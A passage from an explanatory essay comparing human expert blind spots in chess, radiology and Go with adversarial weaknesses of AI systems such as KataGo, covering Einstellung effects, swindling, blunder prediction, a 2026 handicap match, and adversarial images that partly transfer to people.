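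The researchers think this happens because recognising a pattern directs a player's attention to whatever is relevant to that pattern, so the player searches for a better idea among the pieces that suggested the first one. The effect also persists after the pattern is removed. Players who had just tried the version with the smothered mate took an average of 78 seconds to solve the version without it, compared with 37 seconds for players of similar strength who had not tried the other version first.

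This guidance normally helps a great deal. For a later experiment, reported in *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, Sheridan and Reingold (2014) made two versions of each of eight chess positions by replacing one bishop with a knight, which moved the best move to a different part of the board. Experts spent more time looking at the relevant part from their first few glances, while novices took longer to distinguish it from the rest of the board. Experts chose the best move 93% of the time and novices 52%.

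A player's memory for patterns therefore does roughly the same job as KataGo's policy, and a move it ranks very low may never be considered properly. The similarity is limited, however. KataGo remained vulnerable to the ring even with ten million visits a move, but nobody made the chess players think for an hour after they found the smothered mate, so we don't know how much further thought would help them.

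### When the familiar move is a blunder

The familiar answer was a good one in the smothered-mate position. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, studied what happens when it is bad. They tested 17 experts, with an average rating of 2223, and 17 unrated club players. Each player had up to three minutes to choose White's best move in each of 12 positions. Eight positions were fillers to disguise the purpose of the experiment. In the other four, White seemed to have a familiar checkmate in one corner of the board, but a black piece prevented it.

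In one of the four positions, the tempting first move of the supposed mate was quite good, but another move was better. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose the tempting move. In the other three positions, the tempting move was a blunder that lost material or badly weakened White's position. No expert chose it, and most novices avoided it.

Eye movements again differed between those who moved past the familiar idea and those who did not. Experts first looked at the tempting corner after 0.4 seconds on average and novices after 0.7, so both groups started with the familiar idea. In the position where the tempting move was good, the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked away from the corner. The eight experts and eight novices who chose the tempting move kept looking at it until they answered. When the tempting move was a blunder, both experts and novices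 gradually looked away from it.

When asked about their reasoning afterwards, two of the eight experts and four of the eight novices who had chosen the good move still believed that it led to mate. Most of the others correctly thought that it improved White's position.

Sheridan and Reingold point out that eye movements are imperfect evidence here. A player may look back at a corner of the board because they cannot stop thinking about an idea there, or because they want to check how a plan elsewhere would affect the pieces there. The experts who found the best move glanced back at the corner more often than the others, but more briefly.

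The difference between good moves and blunders is probably due to feedback. A player who examines a blunder finds the reply that refutes it and so has a reason to look elsewhere, while a player who examines a good move finds no such reason. This is plausible, but the experiment had only one position in which the tempting move was good, and all players saw it before the three with blunders, so they may have been more suspicious of mates in the corner by the time they reached those three. The equal score of experts and novices also rests on that one position, and with 17 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

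One of the positions in the second chess experiment described above complicates this further, because a bad result did not free many players from the familiar idea. The familiar move led by force to a lost game, yet only 13% of the candidate masters found the best move, against 33% to 50% in the other three positions. The group of grandmasters and international masters scored 75%, their lowest result. The best move was not hard to find in itself, since half of the class C players and 88% of class B found it when the experimenters removed the familiar move.

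So a familiar but losing move can fool experts if they stop looking before they see why it loses. In Sheridan and Reingold's positions, the defence was apparently easy to spot. Similarly, a longer search usually exposes the gift attack on KataGo but often fails to expose the ring attack.

Of these chess results, the losing move is the closest to an adversarial blind spot. It is systematic and serious, and anyone with the diagram can reproduce it. But the evidence comes from a single position and 36 players, none of whom had to defend against an opponent trying to bring it about.

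### Does expertise make people rigid?

Many psychologists have thought that an expert's knowledge can hide a better answer. In a version of a common creativity test, Jennifer Wiley (1998) gave people three words and asked for a fourth that goes with all of them. One set was "plate", "broken" and "shot", for which the answer is "glass". Someone who follows baseball is likely to think of "home plate" first and get stuck on "home". People who knew more about baseball did worse on misleading items like this one.

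Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg (1989) changed the rules of bridge and had experts and novices play the new versions against a computer. Some changes were superficial, such as new names for the suits. A deeper change had the player of the lowest card in a trick lead the next one, instead of the trick's winner. The superficial changes hurt novices more, and the deeper change hurt experts more.

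In *Reconsidering the Trade-off Between Expertise and Flexibility* (2010), the management researcher Erik Dane built a general theory on findings like these. He argued that as people gain experience in a field, their picture of how it works becomes more stable, which makes it harder for them to adapt to new conditions or come up with radically new ideas. He called this stability cognitive entrenchment. He expected it to be weaker in people whose work keeps changing, or who regularly give their attention to matters outside their field. The paper contains no new experiment.

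The chess results seem to contradict the earlier studies, since the strongest players were the least affected. Bilalić and colleagues argue that those studies did not test experts in their own area of expertise. Bridge with new rules is a different game, and knowing about baseball doesn't make anyone an expert at word puzzles. They also mention a study in which waitresses and bartenders judged the water level in a tilted glass worse than other people did. A more carefully controlled replication found the reverse.

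Their objection to the bridge study is fair. The experts' bigger drop also doesn't prove that they were worse at adapting than the novices. They still played the altered game better, and they had more to lose when the rules changed because their large lead depended on the old rules. Wiley's study is stronger evidence that knowledge can do harm, because the people who knew more did worse than the people who knew less.

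None of the chess experiments shows a reversal of that kind. Several players weaker than candidate master also tried the position with two mates, and all of them missed the shorter one. A weaker player would therefore not have helped a candidate master find it, whereas an amateur would have helped KataGo with its rings.

Better players find more of the answers, but that doesn't quite settle whether expertise makes people rigid. The set effect is how much less often players find the better solution when a familiar one is also available, so it can only appear in players who are able to find the better one. Class C players never found the three-move mate, whether or not the familiar smothered mate was available, so they showed no effect. Class A players found it 63% of the time without the smothered mate and, judging by the few weaker players who tried, almost never with it. The difference was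 100 percentage points for candidate masters, 82 for masters and 50 for international masters. The grandmasters all found the three-move mate even when the smothered mate was available. So on any given problem, the effect probably rises with skill until players can reliably find the better answer without the distraction, then falls as they learn to find it despite the distraction. Studies of players at different skill levels could easily reach opposite conclusions.

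If this is right, harder positions should mislead grandmasters too. A third experiment by Bilalić and colleagues suggests they can. They recruited 12 specialists in one particular opening and showed them three positions. In the first, a well-known pawn advance is the right plan. In the second, a bishop stands on a different square and the plan fails. All 12 players solved both. In the third, the bishop is still on the bad square, but a knight has also moved, and the plan works again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the seven other players did. Most of those who failed mentioned the plan and rejected it. Their fairly advanced knowledge of an exception to the rule misled them.

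This experiment had no version of the third position without the misleading bishop, so the grandmasters may have done better just because they are better at chess. The researchers say that knowledge probably played a part. They also concede that chess may be a poor place to look for rigid experts, because players constantly meet new positions. Dane could make the same point in defence of his theory.

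Outside games there is little evidence, but one study of bushfires fits the same pattern. Stephan Lewandowsky and Kim Kirsner (2000) found that expert firefighters made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread, depending on the context in which they saw the problem. Only the most senior expert got the contradictory case right.

A set effect's duration matters as much as its strength. The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma (1990) gave 12 chess players four problems that they could solve by smothered mate, then one that also had two shorter solutions. Ten of the 12 missed both. He then had half of the players practise one of the shorter solutions and half the other, and showed them the problem again. They used the solution they had just practised and still missed the other. The only players to escape the effect at any point were a master, who avoided it the first time, and a grandmaster,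 who saw both shorter solutions.

This looks a lot like what happened to KataGo, which learned to stop one ring attack and then lost to a slightly different one, but the comparison is limited. Saariluoma told his players to find a mate as fast as possible, so they had little reason to keep looking and lost nothing by missing the second solution. They had also practiced for only a few minutes, whereas the hardened Go network had trained against rings for nine rounds. No chess experiment has used nearly that much training to try to overcome the effect in people.

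### The gorilla in the lung scan

The best-known example of experts missing something obvious comes from medicine. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung CT scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last case. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

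The radiologists' knowledge didn't hide the gorilla and may even have helped a little, though people often cite this as a case of expertise making people blind. The researchers also tested 25 people with no medical training, and none of them saw it. The task caused the failure, because someone looking for small, pale, round spots pays little attention to anything else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and it also happens to people with no special skill. In a famous 1999 experiment, about half of those counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

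Radiologists also have no medical reason to look for a gorilla, so Lauren Williams and colleagues (2021), in *The Invisible Breast Cancer*, repeated the experiment with a real medical finding. They asked 50 radiologists to check scans for lung cancer, and the last scan also showed a breast tumour 9.1 centimetres across. Two thirds missed it, and 30% missed swollen lymph nodes in the same scan. More experienced radiologists did no better. But when the researchers asked another 30 to look for a wider range of abnormalities, only 3% missed the tumour and 10% missed the lymph nodes.

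The effects in the chess and lung-scan experiments are easy to confuse because attention fails in both, but they differ in what misdirects it. In chess, the cause is something the player has learned. All the players had the same instructions, and moving one bishop was enough to make the shorter mate visible. This is a set effect, like the one in the water jar experiments, where people without the training did better. In the lung scans, the cause is the instruction, since changing what the radiologists were looking for removed nearly all the misses and years of experience made no measurable difference. Wiley's baseball puzzles also show a set effect. The bridge study is harder to classify, because a habit that no longer fits the rules isn't hiding a better answer to the same problem.

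Radiologists who have found one abnormality in an image become more likely to miss a second. This error, known as satisfaction of search, may be similar to the one chess players make. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the first finding may draw attention to features of the same kind, just as the smothered mate draws attention to its own squares, but they add that the causes are still disputed. If radiologists stop looking too soon, the likeness to chess is weaker, because the chess players who failed had searched for as long as those who succeeded.

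The distinction matters both for preventing such errors and for exploiting them. Radiologists found most of the missed tumours when given a broader instruction, but the chess players already had the right instruction and were trying to follow it. An attacker exploiting a set effect has to know what the victim has learned, but may be able to get something past a radiologist just by knowing that they are searching for nodules.

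## How do experts lose positions they should win?

Experts usually lose winning positions by missing one or two necessary moves, and a losing opponent can make those moves hard to find. In chess, a swindle is a legitimate attempt to save a lost position by playing for the opponent's likely mistakes instead of putting up the objectively best resistance. The American writers I. A. Horowitz and Fred Reinfeld complained in 1954 that swindles decided countless games but nearly all chess books ignored them.

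Like the Go adversary, a swindler has to create the difficulty during a real game, whereas the psychologists handed chess players a diagram.

### Evans against Reshevsky

In the US Championship of 1963–64, Samuel Reshevsky, who won the title seven times in his career, was a knight ahead of Larry Evans. Evans, playing White, later wrote that Black could win as he pleased. Chess players label the columns of the board a to h and the rows 1 to 8. The game ended as follows:

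- **47.h4.** Evans advanced a pawn on the edge of the board. The move looked pointless, but the pawn could now go no further.
- **47...Re2+ 48.Kh1.** Reshevsky gave check with his rook, and Evans moved his king into the corner.
- **48...Qxg3.** Reshevsky's queen took a pawn and threatened checkmate on the next move. But Evans now had no legal move with his king or any pawn. Only his queen and rook could move.
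- **49.Qg8+ Kxg8.** Evans put his queen next to the black king, and Reshevsky took it.
- **50.Rxg7+.** Evans offered his rook as well. Taking it would be stalemate, and if Black left it alone, it could go on giving check along the seventh row forever. The players agreed a draw.

Reshevsky would still have won with 48...Qg6, bringing his queen back to defend. Instead, he took the pawn and threatened mate, which is usually a very good move.

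Reshevsky judged the position correctly, since he was winning until that capture, whereas KataGo misjudges the ring for most of the game. Evans therefore exploited a mistake in finishing a won game, while the ring attack exploits a wrong evaluation of who is winning. Reshevsky would also have been very unlikely to fall for the same moves a second time, but a player who copied the ring attack could beat the unpatched KataGo day after day. A single swindle is therefore not an adversarial blind spot, though a weakness that lets many different swindles succeed might be.

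### Why the winning side goes wrong

David Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster and behavioural economist, names four such weaknesses in his book *The Complete Chess Swindler* (2020): impatience, hubris, fear and the need to stay in control.

Impatience and hubris both reduce the effort a player puts into checking moves. An impatient player takes what looks like the shortest route to the end of the game, while an overconfident one feels safe and stops asking what the opponent can do. The Indian grandmaster Parimarjan Negi similarly advises would-be swindlers that opponents want to work less as they get closer to winning.

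Fear and the need for control can make a player too careful. In 1904 the American Frank Marshall, the most famous swindler in chess, was losing to Georg Marco in Monte Carlo and offered him a pawn. Marco would have won by taking it, but Marshall would first have won a rook and held up Marco's most dangerous pawn for a while. Marco instead played a quiet bishop move that he thought would end Marshall's tricks, but it let Marshall stop the pawn just after it became a queen. Marco later made another mistake and lost.

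Shortage of time makes all of this worse, because a player with seconds left has to rely on intuition. A swindler can also exploit his own shortage of time. In Havana in 1965 the Czech grandmaster Luděk Pachman realised he was losing to the Polish player Zbigniew Doda. He saw a trap, but it would work only if Doda took the first move for a blunder. Pachman had more than an hour left for 13 moves, and he waited until he had only three minutes before setting the trap. Doda glanced at Pachman's clock, thought for at most 30 seconds and fell for it, though he had plenty of time.

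These stories can't tell us how often swindles work. Marshall published a book of his in 1914, and nobody collects the attempts that failed.

### The swindler's decision rule

Count a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Let $v(m,r)$ be the score that follows if a player makes move $m$ and the opponent answers with $r$. The minimax rule, which assumes perfect replies, chooses the move with the best worst case:

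$$\max_m \min_r v(m,r).$$

A swindler instead estimates the probability $p(r\mid m)$ that this particular opponent will answer $m$ with $r$, and chooses the move with the best average:

$$\max_m \sum_r p(r\mid m)\,v(m,r).$$

Suppose that a solid defence in a bad position scores 0.05 on average, because the opponent occasionally spoils even a simple win. A trap loses at once to one reply, which this opponent finds 70% of the time, and scores ½ against anything else. The trap is worth

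$$0.7\times 0 + 0.3\times 0.5 = 0.15,$$

three times as much as the solid defence. It remains the better choice as long as the opponent finds the right reply less than 90% of the time.

These two moves both have a minimax value of zero because both lose against perfect play, so the swindler gives up nothing in theory by setting the trap. In an objectively drawn position, however, a safe move guarantees ½, so a trap that wins if the opponent errs and loses otherwise is worth playing only if the opponent errs more than half the time.

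The rule depends on an accurate estimate of how likely the opponent is to find the right reply. If the opponent in the example finds it 95% of the time, the trap scores 0.025 on average, half as much as solid defence. The English grandmaster John Nunn warns that players in bad positions try to create confusion too early far more often than too late, which suggests that they overestimate their chances of fooling their opponents.

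This is the same reasoning as throwing paper against someone who favours rock, and the swindler can be countered in the same way. But the swindler has very little access to the opponent's thinking. Marshall had only a general idea of how strong players think, what he knew of Marco, and what he could see across the board.

### Which positions cause blunders?

Game databases can supply some of the probabilities that a swindler has to guess. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied about 200 million games between amateurs on a free internet server and about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They kept only positions with at most six pieces. Computers have solved all of these by working backwards from final positions, and a tablebase lists the result of perfect play for each one. The tablebase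 can therefore identify blunders, meaning moves that turn a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, without relying on an engine's estimate.

The researchers excluded positions that were already lost, where no move can make the result worse. That left 24.6 million decisions by the amateurs and 880,000 by the top players.

A position's blunder potential $\beta$ is the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a player has 20 legal moves and 12 of them throw away the win, $\beta$ is 0.6. Blunder potential mattered more than skill. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, adding 0.2 to the blunder potential raised the error rate more than being rated 600 points lower did. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

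A rough formula fits the data fairly well. Suppose a player is $c$ times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder. The chance of a blunder is then

$$\frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}.$$

The best fit for $c$ is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. With $c=100$, a player errs about 1% of the time when half the moves are blunders, and about 8% of the time when nine tenths are. Over ten moves in a row, the chance of at least one error is about 9% in the first kind of position and 58% in the second, assuming that each move is an independent risk. So even a world-class player will probably slip if a swindler can keep steering the game into positions with very few safe moves.

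In the database's online games with three minutes a side, the error rate barely changed while players had more than about ten seconds left, then rose sharply below that. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more, presumably because they were stuck. Weak players with five to eight seconds left in fairly safe positions made fewer errors than much stronger players with most of a minute left in dangerous positions.

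Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict whether a player would blunder, using a sample in which half the decisions were blunders. The features of the position gave 75% accuracy. The players' ratings alone gave 55% and the time left alone gave 53%, hardly better than guessing, and adding either to the features of the position didn't improve the prediction. A player rated 1800 still nearly always beats one rated 1200, because a game contains many moves and a small advantage on each of them adds up.

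People are worse than the program at predicting blunders. In an online quiz, 720 chess players saw pairs of positions and picked the one in which White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, against 79% for the program. A simple count of bad moves is therefore a better guide to where opponents go wrong than a swindler's intuition.

In a handful of common positions, the stronger amateurs blundered more often than the weaker ones. In each, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so nobody was giving up the win as a gamble. Experiments on the Einstellung effect never produced this reversal. A familiar winning method that fails in those positions would explain it, but the researchers did not test this. Nobody set the positions as traps.

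The researchers also found that in positions with only one safe move, players blundered more when the refutation was hard to find. The best bait therefore tends to require a difficult follow-up, as Evans's did, which makes swindling hard for the swindler too. In positions with only one bad move the pattern reversed, and they could not say why. They left open whether stronger players actually steer their opponents into dangerous positions.

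### Programs that expect mistakes

Programmers have tried to automate the swindler's rule since at least 1990, when Peter Jansen wrote about what he called speculative play. Anderson and colleagues describe it as a refinement of minimax. If two moves lead to a draw with perfect play, but people tend to go wrong after one of them, that one is better in practice. Jansen worked on endgames such as king and queen against king and rook, which the side with the queen should win but people find difficult. A program with a tablebase can defend by delaying the loss as long as possible. A speculative program can instead look for the move after which a person is most likely to make a mistake.

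V. Scott Gordon and Ahmed Reda designed a more general method in 2006, called trappy minimax, and tried it in a program for the board game Othello. The program compares a position's scores at shallow and deeper levels of search. A reply that scores well in a shallow search and badly in a deep one is a likely trap, because a person may not look far enough ahead to see the problem. The program adds a bonus for such traps and will sometimes play a slightly inferior move to set one. It needs no records of human games, but it assumes that the opponent searches less deeply than it does. That assumption would suit the gift attack on KataGo better than the ring attack, which often works even against an enormous search.

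Maia, a chess program from 2020, predicts the move that a person of a given rating will play, whereas most engines look for the best move. It learned from millions of online games and is right about half the time. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced Maia, also describes networks trained to predict blunders, in some tests using only the board position. It defines a blunder as any move that cuts the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. This definition is less exact than the tablebase one, but it covers whole games instead of only positions with a few pieces left. Maia-2, from 2024, replaced the separate networks for different ratings with a single one that takes both players' ratings into account.

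Maia itself does not try to trick anyone. But its predictions are just the probabilities $p(r\mid m)$ that the swindler's rule requires, so a program could combine them with a strong engine's evaluations to choose the move with the best average result. Such a program would need no access to the victim beyond a rating. It would exploit the mistakes that players of that strength have in common, not those of one person. (Researchers have trained adversaries on people's own responses, but in simple laboratory tasks outside games.)

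The clearest demonstration that experts lose winning positions comes from chess bots that start with fewer pieces. Volunteers who develop Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, have put bots on the chess site Lichess that start without a knight, a rook or the queen. An ordinary engine would rate a game as lost if it started a knight down, but the knight-odds bot has beaten grandmasters in fast games. The bots choose moves on the assumption that the opponent is weaker, so they keep the position complicated, whereas an engine that assumes perfect replies might allow exchanges that make it easy for the opponent to win.

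These wins are easier to explain than KataGo's losses. The bots are far stronger than the people they play, whereas the Go adversary loses to a novice. A fast game also gives a grandmaster less time to find accurate moves than a long one would. The bots' success shows that even a large advantage can be lost, but we can explain it without assuming a hidden flaw in the way grandmasters think.

### Shin Jin-seo and the 99% lead

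In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo and lost one, although the usual computer estimate gave him a nearly certain win at the start of each. In every game he had two extra stones and far more time than KataGo. 이 (2026) set out these terms before the match in *“2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, and added that the players would complete all three games whatever the score.

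The handicap stayed at two stones throughout the match, although one early report, 이데일리's *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽* (2026), said it would change with the results. 羊城晚报 reports that Shin again had two stones in the second game, and 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports the same for the third. Shin chose the handicap himself. He told the Korean Go association that nobody could now beat the best programs on even terms, that three stones would probably favour him, and that two seemed worth trying.

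According to 信報, Shin was 18.5 points ahead at the start of the third game and had a 99% chance of winning. The estimate probably came from KataGo, because KataGo supplies the win-rate graph for the television channel that showed the game. The other two games began with the same handicap, so the estimate should apply to them too.

The 99% estimate can't have been Shin's real chance of beating KataGo. If it had been, he would have had only a 3% chance of losing at least one of three games. KataGo's estimates come from self-play, so 99% means roughly that a player as good as KataGo would win from there, and people are not that good. Lee Se-dol, who lost 1–4 to AlphaGo in 2016, says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go* that he has lost to AI even with a two-stone start. According to the Chinese-language site 华侨网 (2026), the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo noted that KataGo had beaten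 professionals overwhelmingly at this handicap.

A player can lose a large lead without making one disastrous move if a stronger opponent gains a little on most moves. The third game lasted 221 moves, about 110 of them Shin's. An average loss of a sixth of a point on each of his moves would have erased all 18.5 points. So the games are better evidence of how many small errors a strong human makes than of a particular weakness that KataGo found. Nothing in the match reports suggests that KataGo was using a model of Shin or setting traps for him.

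Shin resigned the first game, on 17 July. 강 describes an unexpected early move followed by a crushing defeat. Two days later, 羊城晚报 reports, he changed his approach and chose an opening with a long, well-known sequence of moves that settled a large part of the board at once, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. The plan worked until the middle of the game, when KataGo counterattacked and Shin thought for a while that he was losing. He recovered and won by 4.5 points. 천 (2026) notes in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that this made him the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, though with a handicap.

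In the deciding game, on 21 July, he avoided a big fight in the middle of the board. He began an attack with move 80 and used it to secure territory. 华侨网 reports that he then played safely and kept recounting the score. He won by 11.5 points, so KataGo had gained about seven points over the whole game.

Shin's handicap and extra time made the match uneven. He won by keeping most of his starting lead, which did not require KataGo to misjudge anything, so he was not attacking a blind spot. A player with a lead should want as few dangerous decisions as possible, so Shin settled large areas early and stayed out of fights. This is the opposite of swindling, where a player tries to create as many dangerous decisions as possible.

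羊城晚报 also describes a difficulty peculiar to playing a machine. When a strong program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent assumes that the program has already worked out the answer, which affects the opponent's nerves and choice of moves. The assumption is usually right, but when KataGo leaves a surrounded ring undefended, it has usually misjudged the position, and an opponent who trusts it will miss the chance to win.

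## Can people be fooled by methods built to fool networks?

Methods built to fool networks also work on people, but usually much less well. Slight changes to a photograph can shift what people report seeing, by a few percentage points in most experiments and by far more in one. Programs trained on records of human choices can steer other people's choices in simple laboratory games. Chatbots change people's opinions even more easily, though someone who changes their mind after hearing an argument hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

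In most of these experiments, a computer searches for the weakness, as it did in the attacks on KataGo, whereas a chess player attempting a swindle has to guess where the opponent will go wrong.

### How to build an adversarial image

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, and returns a probability for each label it knows. Suppose $x$ is a photograph of a cat and an attacker wants the classifier to answer "dog". The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that makes "dog" as probable as possible while keeping every number within a small distance $\epsilon$ of its original value:

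$$\max_{\delta} P(\text{dog}\mid x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{for every } i.$$

With white-box access, the attacker can calculate how a tiny change in each number would affect the probability of "dog". The attacker moves every number slightly in the helpful direction, pulls back any that have gone past the limit, and repeats. Brightness normally runs from 0 to 255, so a limit of 2 leaves a picture that looks almost unchanged.

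Small changes can matter this much because there are so many of them. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing each number by one step in the right direction moves the network's score for "dog" by 0.0001, and that these effects add up. Changing all of them moves the score by about 15. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.04. Real networks are more complicated, but this is roughly why they can classify images correctly despite random noise and still fail on an optimised pattern that is no stronger.

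An image built to fool one network often fools others with a different design or different training data, probably because the networks learned from similar pictures and came to rely on many of the same cues. An attack may also exploit quirks of the network it was built on, so it doesn't always transfer to others. The best-known adversarial image, a panda that one network labels a gibbon, transfers rather poorly. An attacker can improve the odds by optimising against several networks at once, which favours changes that work on all of them. The resulting image may even fool a network the attacker has no access to.

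### Cats, dogs and 63 milliseconds

Nobody has white-box access to a brain, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether attacks built on networks would transfer to people. They optimised images against ten networks together and added a layer that imitates how the eye blurs things away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 steps out of 255, which is enough to notice.

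Their 38 participants saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Any added pattern might make an image harder to recognise, so the researchers also showed images with the same pattern turned upside down. The upright pattern fooled two networks that weren't used to build the images 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the type of image, but the flipped one changed their answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

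People also made more errors with the upright pattern than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an average difference of 4 to 9 percentage points. Many participants did not show the effect. Of the 35 who sorted cats from dogs, 22 did worse with the upright pattern.

In another condition, both answer options were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered to make a network classify it as a dog, then have to say whether it was a cat or a dog. They chose the attack's target label more than half the time, so the alteration biased them towards that label as well as degrading the image. The bias was reliable only when they answered quickly.

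Elsayed and colleagues report that people with unlimited time generally saw the images correctly. They suggest that the brain's many feedback connections, which the networks lacked, may protect people who have time to use them. Alternatively, they suggest, people may be just as vulnerable as networks, but to different images that nobody can find by attacking networks without feedback connections.

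### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, removed the time limit and first repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people. The error rate was 13.5% with the upright pattern and 8.9% with a flipped one. But a strong pattern might have covered the parts of a picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, so they designed a test that avoided this problem.

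In the new test, people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like a named thing. For example, one version of an omelette photograph might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to pick the more catlike version in some rounds and the more trucklike one in others. Their choices changed with the question, so they cannot have been picking whichever image looked more distorted.

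Even when no pixel value changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, people chose the networks' favoured version 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the researchers had not used to build the images chose it 85.3% of the time. The human preference grew with stronger changes, up to 16 steps, and averaged 5 to 7 percentage points above chance across all strengths. Each version of the experiment had nearly 400 participants. It needed many because it takes about 2,500 answers to put a 52% preference two standard errors above chance.

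A preference of 52% is a very faint leaning, which a forced choice can reveal because people have to answer even when they see no real difference. It does not mean that anybody mistook an omelette for a cat. When the researchers showed single images and asked what they were, people made few errors, even at 16 steps. The network's error is far more serious because it confidently gives the wrong label when the right one is available.

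### Guessing what the machine said

People can also often work out what a network has mistaken an image for. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) reports eight experiments in which 1,800 people were told that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and were asked to guess those answers. None of the images had been made with human vision in mind.

The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects. When people chose between the network's label and a random one from the set, they picked the network's 74% of the time. They could do more than match colours. When they had to choose between the network's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a golden blob, they tended to favour the first for 71% of the images. With all 48 labels on the screen, the network's label was among people's five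 most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance. The results were similar for patterns resembling television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small disturbed patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with misleading textures.

Reports of this work often quote higher figures, such as 98%. The 98% figure is the share of participants who did better than chance, not the share of answers that matched the network's.

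In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that the agreement depends on which answers people can choose from. One pattern contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network calls it a volcano. People may choose "volcano" over a random label just because volcanoes are orange. Dujmović and colleagues therefore also offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which share the same superficial feature. They concluded that the agreement is weak and varies with the images and the design of the test. Zhou and Firestone's comparison of first and second choices partly answers this objection, but it also shows that agreement falls from 94% of the images to 71% when the alternatives are closer.

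Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone believing there is a dog in the sky. Their participants could see what was bagel-like about the blob, but few would have called it a bagel unprompted. The networks could not express this difference because they had to choose the best label from a fixed list. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people and networks can use some of the same visual cues, but not that the images fool people.

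### Images from networks that are harder to fool

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got much larger effects on people by attacking networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial examples until it labels most of them correctly. Many of the faint patterns that mislead an ordinary network no longer mislead one trained this way. A change that still fools it probably has to alter something that matters more for recognising the object, so it is more likely to affect people.

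The 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. With the strongest changes in the main tests, about 90% of answers did not name the animal in the original photograph. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Changes of the same size built on an ordinary network did not make people more likely to name the intended animal. Follow-up tests with viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds gave much the same results, so the effect did not depend on very brief viewing. Changes had to be about twice as strong to mislead people as often as they misled the robust networks.

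These changes were small compared with the difference between two photographs, but much larger than the smallest ones Veerabadran and colleagues tested. The researchers measured the size of a change by squaring the change in each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 1, then adding the squares and taking the square root. By this measure, two ordinary photographs are about 130 apart, and the changes were limited to 30. A change of 30 spread evenly over the image would shift each value by about 20 steps out of 255.

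With nine labels to choose from, 60% is a strong preference. It doesn't quite show confident misidentification, because participants could not answer "none of these" and did not rate how sure they were. It is also unclear whether they were wrong. Elsayed and colleagues assumed that an altered photograph of a cat is still a picture of a cat, which is reasonable if people with plenty of time still see a cat. But if most people see a dog, they may be describing the altered picture correctly.

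Stanislav Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes showing a lecture audience two altered images that had fooled a network he had designed to resist attacks. Given a short list of labels, the audience overwhelmingly agreed with the network that an altered image of a house showed a road and an altered image of the sea showed a mountain. No pixel value had changed by more than 8 steps out of 255. Fort argues that researchers should perhaps stop counting such cases as failures of the network. The test was informal and used only two images, but the argument is good. The more people agree with a network's apparent errors, the less clear it is that they are errors. An altered medical scan would be a clearer case, because the patient either has a tumour or does not.

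Of the image experiments, then, this one comes closest to an adversarial blind spot in people. (It does not follow that people and robust networks always agree, and there are images on which they clearly don't.)

### Training an adversary on human choices

In the image experiments, researchers attack networks trained to label pictures and rely on the attacks carrying over to people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, instead built a network to imitate people and attacked it.

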